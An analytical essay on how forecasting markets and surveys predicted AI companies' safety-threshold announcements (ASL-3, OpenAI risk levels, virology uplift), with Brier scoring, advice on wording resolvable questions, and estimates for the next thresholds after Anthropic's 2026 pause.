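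#### The same announcement, resolved as Yes

Another question creator, Mowshowitz, reached the opposite conclusion within a day. His Manifold question, *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3* ("EOY" means "end of year"), resolved to Yes on 23 May 2025. He had written that he would resolve it according to his best judgement, with large weight on Anthropic's statements.

Traders objected here too. Eric Neyman thought there wasn't yet enough evidence, and another trader argued that the question was about a model's capabilities, not the measures a company applies to it. Someone, evidently Mowshowitz, replied that a model is ASL-3 if the company has to deploy the precautions, because "that's how actual danger works!"

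This is a weak reading of Anthropic's policy, because the company deliberately takes precautions before it knows whether they are needed. But Mowshowitz had another possible ground for resolving the question to Yes, which the objectors didn't address. His question also counted "low-level autonomous capabilities", which he provisionally defined as enough to tempt reasonable people to give a model real tasks with something at stake. By May 2025 many programmers were giving models such tasks. His rules also allowed him to resolve to a percentage in cases of genuine uncertainty, though he had set a high bar for this. A percentage would have suited "cannot rule out" better than Yes or No.

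A third market, Manifold's *The first Anthropic-trained AI system to qualify as ASL-3*, depended on why the model qualified. In one snapshot, 21 traders gave a 90% chance that the reason would be misuse rather than autonomy. The market's creator had planned to use version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy, but in May 2025 replaced its autonomy test with the newer thresholds because Anthropic had restructured the policy. When asked whether Opus 4 settled the question, the creator answered "not yet". As of 24 November, the creator planned to count Opus 4.5 instead, because it seemed to qualify much more clearly on the basis of weapons risks.

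The training-date market resolved on that day, based on Opus 4. Both markets cited version 1.0, but their creators treated different models as the first to reach ASL-3. Anthropic had given them no sentence that matched either question, so neither creator was being careless.

### Scoring the April forecast

A Brier score measures how far a forecast was from the outcome. For a question with several answers, it adds up the squared errors:

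Brier score = Σ (probability given to an answer − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other answer. A perfect forecast scores 0, and putting 100% on a wrong answer scores 2.

In April 2025, traders in the credible-report market gave a 21% chance to the quarter in which Anthropic made its announcement. The table shows how their odds changed, with the older quarters combined.

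| Date of the first credible report | Odds in April 2025 | Odds on 24 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 19% | 6% |
| January to March 2025 | 6% | 11% |
| April to June 2025 | 21% | 76% |
| July to September 2025 | 27% | 0.5% |
| Any other date | 27% | 6% |

If the second quarter is the correct answer, it contributes (0.21 − 1)² ≈ 0.624 to the April score. The two answers at 27% together contribute 0.146 and the six older quarters about 0.012, for a total of 0.78. Someone who gave equal odds to all nine answers would have scored 0.89, so the traders did slightly better.

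Splitting the odds equally among all nine answers is a very easy standard to beat, though, because six of them were quarters that had already ended. One of those six could be correct only if a credible report had already come out in that quarter without people recognising it. Someone who split the odds equally among the other three answers would have scored 0.67, which is better than the traders' score. The traders' main error was to expect the report too late, with more than half their odds on dates after June. They had also put a quarter of their odds on dates that had almost certainly been ruled out.

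Only eight people had traded by then, and a single outcome can't show whether 21% was a reasonable forecast. If a forecaster gives 21% to many events, about a fifth of them should happen. The score also depends heavily on the date of the snapshot. The odds from 24 May score about 0.07, but traders had read the announcement by then.

A dispute over wording can affect a score more than the forecast does. The April forecast gave a 72% chance of an ASL-3 announcement, which scores 0.16 if the answer is Yes and 1.04 if it is No. On a question with two answers, a 50% forecast scores 0.5. The April forecast is therefore either very good or very bad, depending on whether a precaution counts as an announcement.

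Larger markets did better on events that didn't happen. Manifold's *Will any LLM released by EOY 2024 be dangerously ASL-3* attracted 74 traders, stood at 20% and 13% in two snapshots, and resolved to No. One commenter quoted Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, who had put the odds of ASL-3 within six to nine months at "maybe 50%". The 39 people who answered Metaculus' *Will an LLM pass an ARA evaluation before 2025?* (2023), which concerned tests of whether a model can copy itself and adapt without help, gave a 1% chance of Yes, and the answer was No. In April 2025, traders put the chance of an ASL-4 announcement by the end of that year at 7%, and none came.

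### How other forecasts compared with events

Forecasters mostly expected high test scores and company announcements to come later than they did. But in the one large trial of AI's practical help in a laboratory that had published forecasts, forecasters expected AI to help more than it did.

#### AI Digest's survey for 2025

AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI for a general audience, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). As a group, the respondents were not sceptical about AI progress, since half expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

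| Benchmark | What it measures | Best score given to respondents at first | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking challenges | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

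These are good forecasts for a year in which several scores more than doubled. Many respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Depending on the benchmark, 70% to 87% of those ranges contained it. The average across the five benchmarks was 81%, so respondents judged their own uncertainty fairly accurately.

The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. OpenAI announced o3, with a score of about 24%, while the survey was open. The median forecast before the announcement was below that score, so it was out of date within weeks. The overall median of 40% combines these early forecasts, which were much too low, with later ones that were somewhat too high.

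The forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, with an error of 20 points. Some respondents thought high scores would attract scrutiny, so companies would avoid publishing them. The survey also gave respondents a starting point of 35%, which was too low. Binksmith and colleagues later learned that the US government's AI institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. That gap could account for up to half of the error.

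A similar problem affected the forecast of AI companies' revenue. The survey gave a combined annual rate of $4.7 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, using a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the combined rate was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual rate was $30.4 billion. Starting from $6.4 billion would have reduced the error but not removed it.

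AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. A good record of forecasting benchmark results a year ahead is therefore weak evidence about who is right about when human-level AI will arrive.

#### OpenAI's risk levels

The respondents were much less accurate about OpenAI's risk levels, which resemble safety levels more closely than benchmarks do. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity rating from Low to Medium and a 65% chance that it would do the same for autonomy, and both happened. They gave only a 30% chance of a rise from Medium to High for CBRN weapons, which the organisers also counted as having happened. The Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.32, 0.25 and 0.98, an average of about 0.52. A forecast of 50% on every question would have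 scored 0.50, though three questions are far too few to prove much.

Epoch AI found two main reasons for the error on weapons. Some respondents expected OpenAI to understate the risk, and many doubted that models could help people with basic training make such weapons. Others argued that a model was unlikely to invent a truly new threat. Epoch AI thinks they were right, but under OpenAI's 2023 definition, helping people with basic training was enough by itself for a model to reach the high level.

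OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025, so in May Binksmith and colleagues expected to resolve the weapons question as ambiguous. By the end of the year the organisers had counted it as Yes. This was reasonable, because OpenAI's new definition of High in biology closely resembles one of the two routes to High in the old framework. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be resolved because OpenAI had dropped the category.

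The same wording also confused forecasters on Metaculus. The question *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024) asked whether OpenAI would rate a model at least High for CBRN weapons by the end of 2025. In July 2025, the combined forecast from nine people was 40%. *AI and Biological Risk* later cited 65% for a question with this wording, and a later copy of the Metaculus page shows 10%. OpenAI had been treating a model as High in biology and chemistry since 17 July, so forecasters who settled on 10% probably doubted that a decision under the new framework would count. AI Digest's organisers decided that such a decision did count.

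Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved the following risk levels on Biological and Chemical?* (2025) opened on 1 July 2025, and its only forecaster expected High on 14 April 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which treated the model as High, came out 16 days after the question opened and nine months before the forecast date. Because this was a precaution, a strict reader could again say that OpenAI hadn't reported a model "achieving" the level. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, doesn't make that distinction and describes OpenAI as having classified the model as High.

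#### Virology on a test and in the laboratory

The largest error was on the Virology Capabilities Test, where the typical forecast was more than five years too late. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters estimated when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the test. Most participants expected this after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then tested existing models and found that o3 had already matched that team by April 2025.

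Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate and most worked in biology or medicine, so unfamiliarity with the field doesn't explain their misjudgment. They knew how hard the questions were for people but didn't know how fast the models were improving. The institute thinks models had probably passed another of its thresholds, for long written answers about biological threats.

Forecasters made the opposite error about practical work. Active Site, a nonprofit, ran a trial in which 153 novices spent up to eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models from mid-2025, some without biological safeguards. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports what 77 forecasters expected. The main measure was the share of novices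 who completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages fit five successes among 76 people without AI and four among 77 people with it. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from AI. It is still strong evidence against the median forecast of 27%, which would have meant about 21 successes with AI instead of four.

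The trial tested the same generation of models that led Anthropic and OpenAI to take precautions over help to novices. The companies took those precautions before late 2025, so a forecast of that date was too late. A forecast that models would be useful to novices in the laboratory by mid-2025 overestimated the technology. The companies may still have been right to act, because they had to decide on incomplete evidence, and a plan for an attack or advice on a failed experiment can be dangerous even if most beginners can't finish the work.

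Parry and colleagues showed the forecasters the result and asked them again. The forecasters now expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Forecasters had underestimated progress on a written test by five years, but they may now be expecting too little progress because of one lower-than-expected trial result.

#### The two dates in *AI and Biological Risk*

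*AI and Biological Risk* gave a median forecast of late 2025 for AI that can support novices in acquiring and deploying biological weapons. Whether that was early or late depends on which evidence is used. Anthropic and OpenAI had both taken precautions before the post appeared, which would make the forecast several months too late. Active Site's trial suggests the forecast was too early, but the trial is inconclusive because it tested older models and only part of the work. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, met OpenAI's original standard for help to people with basic training, which would make the forecast almost exactly right.

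The post predicted that AI would be able to help experts develop novel weapons in late 2026. By early December 2026, no leading developer had announced a model that could do this. In November, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.2 below CB-2. FutureSearch's *Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination* attributes this to persistent errors of scientific judgement. By that standard, the forecast date looks somewhat too early. But under the wording Anthropic used until May 2026, a literal reader could have said that Mythos Preview met the threshold in April, which would make the forecast date more than half a year too late.

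In both cases, the wording could introduce errors about as large as those in the forecast itself. The author had rightly warned that "significant support" was hard to define.

#### Forecasts for 2026 that are nearly due

Cotra's forecasts are easier to check because she gave numbers. Her median forecasts for the end of 2026, published in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, included a METR time horizon of 24 hours and a top score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Before making them, she reviewed her 2025 forecasts and found that they were somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and far too low on revenue.

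She was too cautious about the time horizon. By November, METR was reporting that recent models could complete tasks lasting about a working week. If GPT-6 Astra reached 40 hours when it came out in early September and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, it passed 24 hours about 2.7 months earlier:

3.6 × log₂(40 ÷ 24) ≈ 2.7 months

That puts the crossing in June, about six months before the date of her forecast. METR changed its tasks during the year, so the exact figure is doubtful, but 40 hours is close to the top of the range she considered likely. Her index forecast looks much better. Astra scored 166 points in the autumn, and newer models have since scored higher.

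Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026. She defined this as a leading company being able to dismiss all its technical staff and have its progress on relevant benchmarks slow by less than a quarter. METR found in November that AI was still mostly assisting Anthropic's researchers, so this is very unlikely to have happened. Her definition is hard to test because no company will run the experiment, but it is much clearer than "AI can do AI research".

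### Wording questions so that they can be settled

The simplest improvement is to ask a separate question about each thing a developer might do. A forecaster in early 2025 could have replaced "Will Anthropic announce that a system is ASL-3?" with four questions that have fairly clear answers.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Will Anthropic apply ASL-3 safeguards to a model in 2025? | Yes, on 22 May |
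| Will Anthropic say in 2025 that it cannot rule out that a model needs them? | Yes, on 22 May |
| Will Anthropic say in 2025 that it has determined that a model crossed the threshold? | No, on a strict reading of its system cards |
| Will a randomised trial find that AI models from 2025 significantly help novices in the laboratory? | Not in Active Site's trial |

Asking all four questions would also show why forecasters disagree. A forecaster who gives the safeguards a 90% chance and a determination 20% expects a cautious company and slow testing, while one who gives both 30% thinks the technology will take longer.

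A question also needs a rule for what happens if the developer rewrites its policy. The Manifold markets used version 1.0, which gave them a stable definition but no one to apply it. AI Digest relied on OpenAI's current framework and lost a question when OpenAI dropped persuasion. A reasonable compromise is to save a copy of the threshold, use the developer's own decision while the wording stays materially the same, and name someone to apply the saved version if the wording changes. The rules should state how that person will resolve the question if nobody has run the relevant tests. Resolving to N/A loses information but is better than treating a missing test as a No.

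Asking about training dates is usually a mistake unless the developer publishes those dates. A release date or the date of a system card is a less direct measure of capability, but anyone can check it. If the training date matters, the question can ask whether a qualifying model had finished training "no later than" a given date, since a model must normally finish training before its release. The answer options should run well past the expected date, with later periods grouped by year if necessary, so that "Other" doesn't cover every plausible outcome.

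Organisers also need to record the odds over time and the number of forecasters. Closing odds are often near 0% or 100% because the answer has become obvious. Scoring forecasts at fixed points, such as 12, six and three months before the deadline, would show whether anyone saw the event coming. For markets with eight or twelve traders, it would be sensible to ask each trader for a probability instead of treating the price as the view of a crowd.

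Finally, the question has to name the right subject. FutureSearch's question resolves Yes only if Anthropic either states that a model crosses one of the company's next thresholds or activates equivalent safeguards. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met its AI R&D threshold, but it named no model, so FutureSearch didn't treat the announcement alone as enough for a Yes. If the question had said "Anthropic or one of its models", the answer would already be Yes.

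## When the next thresholds are expected

Most of the public forecasts still open date from 2025, come from a handful of people and refer to thresholds that Anthropic has since replaced. Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025) covers CBRN-4, the old threshold for substantial help to state weapons programmes. Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system has reached* (2025) covers the two AI research levels that Anthropic used at the time. On Manifold, *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4* is a series of markets with a new deadline every six months. The table also includes a recent AI-generated forecast from FutureSearch.

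| Event | Forecast | Forecasters | Date of forecast | What has changed since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic reports that a system reached CBRN-4 | 16 October 2027 | 3 | November 2025 | Anthropic replaced CBRN-4 |
| Anthropic reports AI R&D-4 | 14 August 2027 | 2 | November 2025 | Anthropic dropped this level |
| Anthropic reports AI R&D-5 | 22 February 2028 | 2 | November 2025 | Anthropic announced that it had met a similar threshold, but named no system |
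| Anthropic reaches ASL-4 | 50% before 2028 | Apparently 5 | December 2025 | Anthropic's policy no longer defines ASL-4 |
| Anthropic makes an "ASL-4-equivalent" determination | 78% before 21 May 2027 | None (automated) | After 10 November 2026 | Still open |

### Updating the 2025 forecasts

With only two or three forecasters, one person changing their mind can move the date by months. The Metaculus forecasters expected AI R&D-4 about six months before AI R&D-5, but Anthropic dropped the lower level without reporting that it had been reached. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met a threshold much like AI R&D-5. If that announcement counts, the February 2028 forecast for AI R&D-5 was about 15 months too late. It may not count, because the question is about an AI system and Anthropic's determination was about the whole company.

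The CBRN-4 question has a similar problem. It depends on Anthropic using a name that the company has abandoned, so it could remain unresolved for another nine years, until it closes in 2036.

The Manifold odds were inconsistent from the start. Traders gave a 50% chance of ASL-4 before January 2028 and a 48% chance before July 2028. A later deadline can't have lower odds, since it also covers everything that happens before the earlier one. A trader could have bet against the earlier deadline for 50 cents and on the later one for 48 cents. At least one bet had to pay a dollar, so the profit was guaranteed. With about five people in the market, nobody had made that trade.

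Time has also passed. In December 2025, traders gave a 12% chance of ASL-4 before July 2026, and it didn't happen. Removing that possibility lowers the 50% to:

(50% − 12%) ÷ (100% − 12%) ≈ 43%

The same correction moves the date with even odds from about the start of 2028 to the second half of 2029.

The change in Anthropic's policy matters more than this arithmetic. If the question is read literally, Anthropic will probably never report reaching ASL-4. But the market's creator wanted criteria that follow the "intuitive spirit" of the question, and listed AI R&D-5 among the abilities that might lead to ASL-4. On that reading, the November determination may already have resolved the question as yes. The odds should therefore be near 0% or near 100%, depending on which reading the creator chooses.

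### The 78% forecast for May 2027

FutureSearch's forecast is the only one in the table that accounts for the November prospectus. Its question covers three thresholds: CB-2 for novel weapons, automated AI R&D, and "Cyber Tier 2". Cyber Tier 2 comes from Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company published to comply with California law.

FutureSearch held that the prospectus did not settle the question because it concerned the company's expected progress, not the abilities of a current model.

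Activating equivalent safeguards would also count, and the 78% depends mainly on that possibility. Anthropic has a target date of 1 January 2027 for comprehensive monitoring of its own AI development, one of the measures it planned for this stage. It could announce that the new safeguards are running in its next Risk Report, due around February.

The forecast therefore depends largely on how Anthropic describes its work. The answer is Yes if the company writes that it has activated the safeguards required above the threshold, but a strict judge could answer No if it reports only progress towards its roadmap goals, even with the same safeguards running. FutureSearch recognises this risk and adds that a newly public company may be cautious about formal declarations.

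If the Risk Report has a 95% chance of coming out before the deadline, and only the report can lead to a Yes, a 78% forecast implies an 82% chance that the report contains qualifying wording (0.78 ÷ 0.95). That seems too high for a company whose policy no longer sorts safeguards into numbered tiers. FutureSearch also raised its estimate slightly because it expects other evidence that AI is accelerating research across the industry, even though it acknowledges that such evidence can't satisfy the question. The chance of a clear Yes is probably lower than 78%, though Anthropic is probably more likely than that to do most of the underlying work.

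Anthropic has a fairly good record of meeting its roadmap dates. It completed automated testing of its own safeguards more than two months early. The automated system matched or beat the best human attack in all 24 comparisons with Anthropic's bug bounty programmes. Another goal, a prototype of extreme security for its main systems, slipped from May to September 2026. In October, Anthropic judged that it had "broadly achieved" this goal, although it had not concentrated on the corresponding physical security.

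### What the developers expect

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that "as soon as early 2027" its systems could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as AI, energy, robotics and weapons development. That date is the early end of a range, not Anthropic's median estimate. The company expects to have met most of its roadmap goals by then, but the target date for its broadest security goal is 1 July 2027, which could be too late.

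According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Anthropic warned in June 2026 that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors, could arrive within two years. That period ends in June 2028.

OpenAI's leaders have talked more about whether they are ready than about dates. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, who wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". This suggests he expects capabilities to outgrow the safeguards soon, but it doesn't give a date for any Critical level. The overview of Google DeepMind's framework describes procedures for detecting its capability levels throughout a model's life, but it doesn't give dates either.

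More precise estimates should exist in Europe, because each company that signs the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU Code of Practice, must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have already reached. The company can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can use surveys or forecasts made jointly with other companies. It must also explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

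These would probably be the best-informed forecasts available, since the companies know what they are training. But companies submit them to the EU's AI Office as part of a framework, and the Code requires only limited publication. A company that has already reached its top tier for a risk also has no higher tier to forecast. The AI Office itself may make little use of the estimates. The experts who drafted the chapter warned in 2025 that it was "nobody's job" there to scan developments at the frontier, and recommended setting up a unit to do it.

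### Forecasts for each kind of threshold

#### Novel weapons

Anthropic has not yet placed any model above CB-2. The Metaculus forecast of October 2027 was for the older CBRN-4, but it is a reasonable guess for CB-2 too.

Mythos 5 was already close to the threshold, so a modest improvement could be enough, which supports an earlier date. But the remaining weaknesses are in originality and scientific judgement, which seem to improve more slowly than performance on tasks a computer can grade, and this supports a later date. Anthropic's next generation of models is the most likely to cross the threshold, and the company has just decided to delay them.

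Under its roadmap, Anthropic plans to extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses of its models if they cross this threshold, and to share specific threats with policymakers. Biologists might therefore notice Claude refusing more requests before any detailed evidence of a crossing is published. That part of the roadmap still uses the broader definition of novel weapons that Anthropic replaced in May, so it isn't a reliable guide to exactly what would count as a crossing.

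#### Cyberattacks

OpenAI's Astra has already reached the top cyber level, but it is unclear when other companies will say the same about their models. According to FutureSearch, Anthropic places Mythos 5.2 in the lower tier of its compliance framework because the model lacks autonomous, novel offensive capabilities. This is surprising given the attacks Mythos Preview could already develop in April, so Cyber Tier 2 presumably requires something considerably harder.

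#### AI research

After Anthropic's November determination, the next milestones are a named model that meets the threshold and the replacement of human researchers. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended a trend in Anthropic's internal data. Todd projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that research will plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. This fits Anthropic's own range, but the two forecasts aren't independent because both rely on Anthropic's view of its progress.

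OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement can require a pace of progress five times that of 2024. Suppose OpenAI was moving at twice its 2024 pace in October 2026, as METR estimated for Anthropic over a slightly different period, and that this pace doubles every year. The remaining time is:

12 months × log₂(5 ÷ 2) ≈ 16 months

That gives a date of February 2028. The company must sustain the pace for several months, so it could confirm the result around the middle of 2028. OpenAI's alternative test, a superhuman research-scientist agent, could be met earlier.

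#### Open-weight models

The simplest forecast for models that anyone can download adds a lag to the date of a leading closed model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as estimating that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If that lag applied to hacking, an open-weight Chinese model would match Mythos Preview between October 2026 and April 2027, and Astra between March and September 2027.

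These ranges could easily be too early. A Chinese developer may withhold the weights of its best model, and a commenter on StanislavKrym's post thinks the gap has widened because US companies have made it harder to train a rival model on their models' answers.

### From a capability to a credible report

All of these dates concern what models can do or what companies will announce. To forecast public evidence, a forecaster can multiply three probabilities:

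P(credible report by a date) = P(capability reached in time) × P(recognised, given reached) × P(published in time, given recognised)

"In time" means early enough to leave room for testing and review. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that a model reaches a threshold in time, an 80% chance that someone with good access then recognises it, and a 90% chance that the evidence comes out before the deadline:

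0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.43

The numbers are only illustrative, but the last two probabilities should differ a lot between thresholds. The chance that the capability exists is 60% in both examples. For hacking, 95% for each of the last two might be reasonable, which gives a total of 54%. For novel weapons, where the evidence may stay secret, 50% for each would give 15%.

This formula leaves out precautions that a company announces for a threshold its model hasn't reached. If there is a 25% chance of this when the capability doesn't arrive in time, the total chance of an announcement rises by 0.4 × 0.25, or 10 percentage points, to 53%. That total is the relevant number for a question like FutureSearch's.

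For a question about any company, the forecaster has to combine several developers. If two companies each had a 43% chance and their results were unrelated, the chance of at least one report would be:

1 − 0.57² ≈ 68%

The companies use similar methods and progress at similar speeds, so their results are related. The right answer is between 43% and 68%.

### Will AI research keep accelerating?

The strongest reason to expect all these dates to come earlier is that acceleration may compound, as better models help researchers build the next ones sooner. Cotra calculates that the simplest extrapolation of this process leads to superintelligence within a year of November 2026. Cotra calls the extrapolation naive, but thinks METR's findings point to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected.

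An accelerating pace shortens the wait for distant thresholds much more than for near ones. If a threshold is T years away at today's pace, and the pace rises smoothly and doubles each year, the threshold would be reached in log₂(1 + 0.693 × T) years. The table compares this scenario with a return to the earlier pace, which METR thinks was about half of today's.

| Time needed at today's pace | If the pace doubles each year | If the pace returns to the earlier rate |
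|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | 9 months | 24 months |
| 24 months | 15 months | 48 months |
| 36 months | 19 months | 72 months |

For a threshold about six months away, compounding saves only a few weeks. Disagreement about compounding therefore shouldn't change a forecast for May 2027 much, but it could easily change a forecast for 2029 by more than a year.

The main reply to the argument, found in Cotra's own analysis, is that extra research labour has diminishing returns. AI therefore has to provide more and more help just to keep progress at its present speed, and even more to speed it up again.

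METR's evidence weakens this reply but doesn't refute it. Mowshowitz reads METR's report as finding no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check how hard METR looked for one or what evidence would have led it to find one. Finding no bottleneck at double speed is also weak evidence that there would be none at four times the speed, when a shortage of chips or good research judgement would matter more.

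A reasonable forecast for 2027 would give some weight to both compounding and a slowdown. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, which is a good reason to widen the range of any forecast.

### The pause Anthropic announced on 30 November

Anthropic announced several kinds of delay at once in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), and some reports merged them. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a six-week delay in releasing a model, but the six weeks apply to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training the next model. The pause on releases is separate.

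| Measure | Length | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| Later start to pretraining the next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | The training date and every later step |
| Pause on general release of new frontier models | Until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers | Release, and the documents published with it |
| Limits on internal use of one frontier model | During further testing and work on monitoring | Research that would have used the model |
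| No use of a new frontier model to improve later models | 14 days after training | Research on the next generation |

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay to pretraining. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. It could extend the delay in January if it isn't satisfied with its progress, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, after moving dozens earlier. These moves may slow the company more than the delay will, though nobody has estimated by how much.

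The delay should push back the date of any threshold crossing that depends on Anthropic's next generation by at least six weeks. The date when the first model from any company crosses a threshold will move less. If Anthropic would have crossed a threshold on 1 June and OpenAI on 1 July, a six-week delay would move Anthropic to 13 July. OpenAI would then cross first, so the earliest crossing would come 30 days later instead of 42.

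Some readers doubt that the pause is real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic has simply finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that an employee would probably expose a false claim this public. Outsiders can't yet verify the pause, but METR's embedded team may be able to.

#### How much the waiting period matters

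The 14-day waiting period is a trial version of a rule that Amodei wants in law, under which companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model for AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested 14-day and 60-day waits in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In the model, the 14-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 37 days, and the 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days.

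The total delay is longer than one waiting period because each new generation has its own wait. But it is shorter than the sum of the waiting periods because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a path of six more generations before AI reaches an extreme level. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, more than twice the delay Gould and Bostock found.

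These results come from one model and concern superintelligence rather than the next safety threshold. A 14-day wait would make almost no difference for a threshold only one generation away. Amodei had earlier argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but neither version of the rule would add that much time.

Critics want a much longer delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China. Amodei considers a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable". If governments adopted anything like Lifland's proposal, every date in this section would be far too early, but adoption in 2027 is unlikely.

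Amodei's two legislative proposals could matter sooner. One would limit the computing power companies use for AI research. The other, which he prefers, would block the training or deployment of new models until suitable safeguards exist. The dates of new thresholds would then depend directly on progress in safety, so forecasters would have to predict when a regulator will be satisfied as well as how fast the technology will improve.

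### Secrecy and new definitions

A pause on releases can slow progress and also hide it, because a company that does not release a stronger model has less to publish.

Nolan reported rumours, which Anthropic had not confirmed, that the company had used AI to find ways to defeat encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had good reasons not to name the algorithms or disclose their methods, but as a result outsiders know that unreleased models have done something important in security and can't tell whether it would meet a cyber threshold.

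New definitions could move the expected dates in either direction. If Anthropic keeps revising its thresholds as often as it has so far, the wording will change again by August 2027, two months before the Metaculus date for CBRN-4. The Risk Report due around February could prompt a change, because Anthropic will have to apply its current thresholds to several new models and may again find that the wording doesn't fit. The policy on the pace of AI development that Anthropic plans to publish by 15 January is less likely to do so, because the roadmap describes it as a set of proposals for governments.
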